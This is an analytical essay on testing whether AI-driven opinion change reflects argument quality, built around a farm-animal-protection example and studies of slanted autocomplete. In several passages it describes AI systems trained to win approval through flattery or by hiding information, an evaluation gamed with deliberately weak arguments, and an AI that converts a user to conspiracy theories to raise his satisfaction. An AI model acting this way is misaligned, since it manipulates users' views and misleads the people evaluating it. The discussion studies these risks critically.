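The trial shows that the conversations changed opinions but not why. The researchers therefore run a single-session experiment with five groups of 2,000 people. An AI gives the first group strong arguments for protecting farm animals and the second group weak ones. It tells the third group that farm animals deserve protection, without giving any argument, and makes the best case it can against protection to the fourth. The fifth group talks about gardening. The table shows two possible sets of results, as shifts in points compared with the gardening group. The shift after arguments against protection is in the opposite direction to the others.

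| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Strong arguments for protection | 6 | 6 |
| Weak arguments for protection | 4 | 1 |
| Bare assertion | 3 | 0 |
| Arguments against protection | 5 | 1 |
| Argument sensitivity | 1 − 4/6 = 0.33 | 1 − 1/6 = 0.83 |
| Difference between sides | 6 − 5 = 1 | 6 − 1 = 5 |

If answers vary as much as in the earlier meat example, the margin of error is about 0.15 for each argument sensitivity and about 1.7 points for each difference between sides.

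In case A, people moved 3 of the 6 points when the AI stated its view without arguing for it. Weak arguments added 1 point, and replacing them with good ones added 2 more. The AI could also move people almost as far in the opposite direction. If the company's system had leaned against protection, the public would probably have moved against it too, so the public's agreement is almost no evidence for the new view. The view may still be right, but the company needs some other reason to think so.

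In case B, people didn't change their views when the AI stated its view without arguments, and they changed them very little when it gave weak arguments. The sensitivity of 0.83 is close to the 0.85 that a perfect reasoner would score on the earlier exam arguments. The company can conclude that people who heard the strong arguments would have changed their views much less if those arguments had been bad. That is a good reason to read the arguments and take the new view seriously, but it isn't enough to show that the view is right.

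Both conclusions are about arguments that the researchers wrote, so the company also has to find out which arguments its users heard. It could ask some users to share their conversations and have raters grade the arguments in them. If the conversations contained mostly strong arguments, about 3.3 (0.83 × 4) of the trial's 4 points depended on argument quality in case B, and about 1.3 in case A. If they contained mostly weak ones, something else, such as repetition, would have to explain most of the 4 points in case B, because weak arguments moved people by only 1 point in the experiment.

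### Why the 5 points are not a truth advantage

Nobody has an independent answer about how much protection animals deserve, so the difference between sides can't be treated as a truth advantage the way it would be on a factual question. The case for protection may be better. But the AI may also have put more effort into arguing for it, or the audience may already have cared about animals and so been more receptive to those arguments.

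Suppose researchers repeat the experiment in a country where most families raise cattle, and the case *against* protection wins by 5 points. If the difference between sides measured truth, animals would deserve protection in one country and not in the other, even if the farms were identical. A simpler explanation for the different results is that the two audiences started with different values.

The figure is a truth advantage only if researchers know independently which side has better support. They might know this for a factual premise, such as that hens in cages show more signs of stress than hens in barns. An AI could then argue for and against that premise, and the difference in how much it persuades people would show whether their beliefs about hens follow the evidence. The company could learn something about the value shift from this result to the extent that people's support for protection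 depends on those beliefs.

The small difference between sides in case A doesn't prove that their arguments are equally good, because people in that case hardly responded to quality.

### Influence without an argument

A company that gets the results in case B could still be wrong about why the public changed, because AI systems can change opinions without arguing with anyone. Many people use them to finish their sentences. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, while others had an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-3 that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. The researchers had secretly set the assistant to favour one side.

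People with the favourable assistant were twice as likely as people writing alone to argue in their posts that social media is good. In a survey afterwards, 45 per cent of them said it was good, compared with 35 per cent of those who had written alone. The shifts in opinion were small in standardised terms (0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one), but few people noticed the slant. Only 10 per cent of those who agreed with the assistant's slant, and 30 per cent of those who disagreed with it, thought its suggestions were unbalanced.

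The suggestions contained reasons, so some people may have found them convincing. Jakesch and colleagues doubt that this explains everything, partly because the slant appeared in people's first sentences and didn't grow as they read more suggestions. But this evidence is about what people wrote, and their opinions may have changed more gradually.

*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes a later study by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, in which 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. One group got slanted AI suggestions as they typed, and another read the AI's arguments as a list before starting. The suggestions moved opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale compared with writing alone, more than the list did. Writing with the suggestions seems to have had an effect beyond that of the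 arguments themselves. People may infer what they think from what they have just written, or adjust their opinions to match it. A less troubling possibility is that they skimmed the list but read each suggestion closely because it appeared just when they needed something to say.

In a second experiment, with 1,097 people and four other topics, warning participants about the bias before or after they wrote made no difference. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* raises the concern that a biased model with many users could sway a whole population. A single assistant pushes everyone the same way, whereas the effects of different friends' opinions may partly cancel out.

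People also follow an AI that gives its answer without giving reasons. In an experiment from *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy, then saw an AI's answer. They changed their own answer 33 per cent of the time when the AI disagreed and 0.3 per cent of the time when it agreed. Trusting the AI was reasonable, since they had heard that it was trained for the task, but its answers were biased.

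The company could extend its experiment by asking people to write to a politician about farm animals. One assistant would suggest strong reasons to protect them, another would suggest weak ones, and a third would only correct spelling. If the first two moved opinions equally, the strength of the reasons would not explain the effect. But people use these assistants for all kinds of messages, and an assistant can favour a side just by suggesting "slaughter" instead of "processing", which gives raters no argument to grade.

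### Good arguments for one side only

People can weigh every argument they hear correctly, and so do well on a test of argument sensitivity, but still end up with a distorted view if they hear only one side's good arguments. Suppose there are ten independent pieces of evidence that a protection law would bankrupt many small farms and ten that it wouldn't, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 in favour of its side. Someone who starts out 50 per cent sure that it would and hears all twenty should still be 50 per cent sure. Someone with the same starting view who hears only five pieces, all suggesting that it wouldn't, should be 88 per cent sure of that, because the five have a combined likelihood ratio of about 7.6 (1.5⁵).

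Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) saw something similar in *Reactive Writers* when they replayed 19 participants' writing sessions to them and asked what they had been thinking. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media. The AI assistant kept suggesting problems such as fake news and harassment, and the participant accepted them because "no matter how negative the suggestions were, they weren't wrong". Participants felt in control because they could reject any suggestion, but they couldn't choose which ideas the AI showed them.

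Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. People who wrote with the assistant tended to cover the topics it suggested, and their essays covered a narrower range than essays by people who wrote alone. In the interviews, even some people who disagreed with the assistant spent their time answering its points instead of making their own.

The best remedy is to add a group that hears both sides, with the case against protection written by people who believe it, such as farmers' organisations. If this group still moves 5 points towards protection, the one-sided supply of arguments explains little of the 6-point shift. If it moves 1 point, one-sided supply could explain most of it. The company should also check how often each side's best arguments appear in real conversations. The test can't include arguments that no one has thought of yet, as was once true of the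 economic case against socialism. Someone must also decide how much space each side gets, and equal space makes a poor case look better than it is.

### Arguments trained to look good

AI companies commonly train their systems by asking people which of several answers they prefer and rewarding the systems for giving similar answers. Carroll and colleagues warn that this can teach a system to win approval by any available means, such as flattering raters, sounding authoritative or hiding information. If raters prefer arguments that look strong, training will produce such arguments whether or not they are strong.

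Suppose a rater's score for an argument is its real quality plus a bonus for polish, and that the two are independent and follow bell curves with the same spread. If the system writes 100 drafts and keeps the one with the highest score, on average half of that draft's scoring advantage over a typical draft will come from polish. If the standard deviation of polish is three times that of quality, the share rises to nine tenths. The same raters could then put these arguments in the "strong" set of the company's experiment, and people moved by polish would seem to be responding to quality.

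A company could also try to pass the test by making the weak arguments worse. In case A, using weak arguments that moved people only 1 point would raise argument sensitivity from 0.33 to 0.83. The group that hears a bare assertion helps to expose this. The bare assertion moved people 3 points, so arguments that move them only 1 point are less persuasive than no argument, and someone may have chosen them to fail.

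Independent testers can make cheating harder by writing their own arguments, keeping them secret until the experiment and replacing them afterwards. They should also check sources and planted flaws instead of relying only on raters' impressions. These steps don't solve the problem completely, because even secret raters probably like the same kinds of polish as the raters who trained the system. And if a company releases only the versions that pass, it will gradually select systems that are good at passing, even if it never trains them on the test.

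### When standards of argument change

The raters themselves may change after years of reading AI-written text. People already treat polished writing as a sign of expertise. One of Bhat and colleagues' participants said they "started believing in it" because the assistant's vocabulary sounded like that of someone who had researched the subject. The participant later began accepting suggestions before reading them to the end. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) reports systematic differences in how readers perceived writers and their opinions, depending on whether they read the writers' own words or AI-assisted text that the same writers had edited and approved.

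Neither study measured whether people's standards for arguments change over the years. If they do, readers might start to consider a farmer's blunt account of what happens in her barn a poor argument because it lacks the tidy structure they now expect. Raters and participants would share this prejudice, so participants' responses would still match the raters' scores. Argument sensitivity could therefore stay high while both groups became worse at judging arguments.

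Researchers could look for such a change by rating a fixed set of a few hundred arguments every year. The set should include pairs that give the same evidence, once in plain words and once in the style of an AI. If the ratings of the plain versions fall each year relative to those of the AI-style versions, style has started to matter more.

But ratings can also change because people have learned something. After years of talking with AI systems, readers might routinely ask what else could have raised grades at a university with a new exam. They would then rightly rate the exam argument with the hidden tutorials lower than readers do now. So researchers can't assume that the earliest ratings are the best. They can include some arguments about factual questions that later events will settle, such as whether a new law will raise food prices, and check whether the arguments people now prefer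 support true conclusions more often than the ones they used to prefer. This would show whether people had become better judges of factual arguments, but any improvement might not extend to moral ones.

### What a short experiment misses

A single conversation might shift someone's opinion by only 0.1 points, which an experiment with 2,000 people per group would almost certainly miss. If the shifts add up, a hundred such conversations would move that person's opinion by 10 points. Over years, repetition could also lower argument sensitivity, as in the earlier meat-eating example.

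Tomašev and colleagues' simulation of personal AI assistants shows how an effect can start out almost invisible and become large. The values that suit people's circumstances keep changing in the model. People learn from experience to follow them, but the assistant's pull towards its out-of-date estimate of their values slows them down. Let α be how strongly the assistant pulls, λ how fast it updates its estimate, w how fast people learn from experience, and v the speed at which circumstances change. For a single user with no social influence, the eventual distance between the user's values and the ones that suit their circumstances is

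v(α + λ)/(λw).

With the simulation's default settings (α = 0.1, λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05), this comes to 40v. Without the assistant's pull it would be 20v, so the assistant eventually doubles the distance. But if users start with values that suit their circumstances, its pull puts them less than 2 per cent further behind after five steps, so an experiment that short would detect almost none of the effect.

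Users wouldn't necessarily notice the problem later either, because the eventual distance between a user's values and the assistant's estimate of them is v/λ, which doesn't depend on α. A strong pull leaves users much further behind than a weak one, but the assistant seems to understand them equally well in both cases. The model also assumes that some set of values suits each person's circumstances best, which is a large moral assumption. And a simulation can't establish how large the effect is in real life.

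Continuing the randomised trial for years and measuring opinions repeatedly would help, but people would drop out, use other companies' systems and talk to friends in the other group. Researchers could reduce the last problem by randomly assigning whole towns, but they would then need many towns. The company would also probably replace its system several times before the trial ended, so the results would partly reflect systems that nobody uses any more.

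Existing records can fill some of the gap. Qiu and colleagues found the drops in diversity mentioned earlier by looking for sudden bends in the trend on the dates when a chat site switched to a new GPT version. Most other influences change gradually, so a bend on that date suggests the new version caused it. When they followed the most active 1 per cent of users and allowed for differences between them, all six diversity measures pointed to a loss, but only two of the results were statistically significant. The company could look for similar bends in monthly surveys about farm animals. It would still have to rule out other events at the same time, and a bend wouldn't show whether the new version had argued better or just more often.

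### AI that changes the preferences it serves

Even after a careful assessment, the company has to decide whose preferences its next system should follow. Carroll and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an imagined user, Bob. An AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob dislikes them at first, so the first one scores −100. But it also turns him into a conspiracy theorist, so each later one scores +100. If the AI aims to maximise Bob's total satisfaction, as he feels it at each moment, it does best over three or more rounds by converting him.

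The company faces a similar choice. If it trains its next system on the public's new view of farm animals, it rewards the old system for changing people's minds, however it did so. If it trains on the old view, it may prevent people from changing their minds for good reasons. Regular retraining doesn't guarantee that people can get out of a view they are stuck in, because they will keep saying that they want systems that share it.

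The company could also follow the view people would have reached without AI, which the group in the randomised trial that had no conversations helps to estimate. But it would then give up any improvement from AI. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible aims for an AI system and find that each either invites unwanted influence or is too cautious to be practical. The most cautious would let the AI act only in ways that every version of a person prefers to it doing nothing. If someone's views on farm animals had changed, their old and new selves might agree only that the AI should stay silent.

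*Constructive Alignment* proposes limits on how far and how fast a system may shift someone's preferences. A limit could prevent the largest mistakes, but it would treat cases A and B alike, since strong arguments moved people by 6 points in both. The company could use the test to treat them differently. In case A, it could train on the view of people who hadn't had the conversations. In case B, it could provisionally adopt the new view if the result held up over longer use and when people heard both sides. The company would then have more to gain from a high score, so it would be more important for somebody else to run the test.

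Researchers also need to collect the opinions, arguments and ratings for this test while people still disagree. If people came to agree, researchers could no longer find raters who disagreed about the question or people willing to write the case for the other side. Qiu and colleagues simulated 100 people, each played by a small AI model, who repeatedly consulted an AI authority that learned its views from them. On all four topics, the group converged on a position near one end of the scale. Real people may not behave like this, because they also talk to one another and learn from experience.
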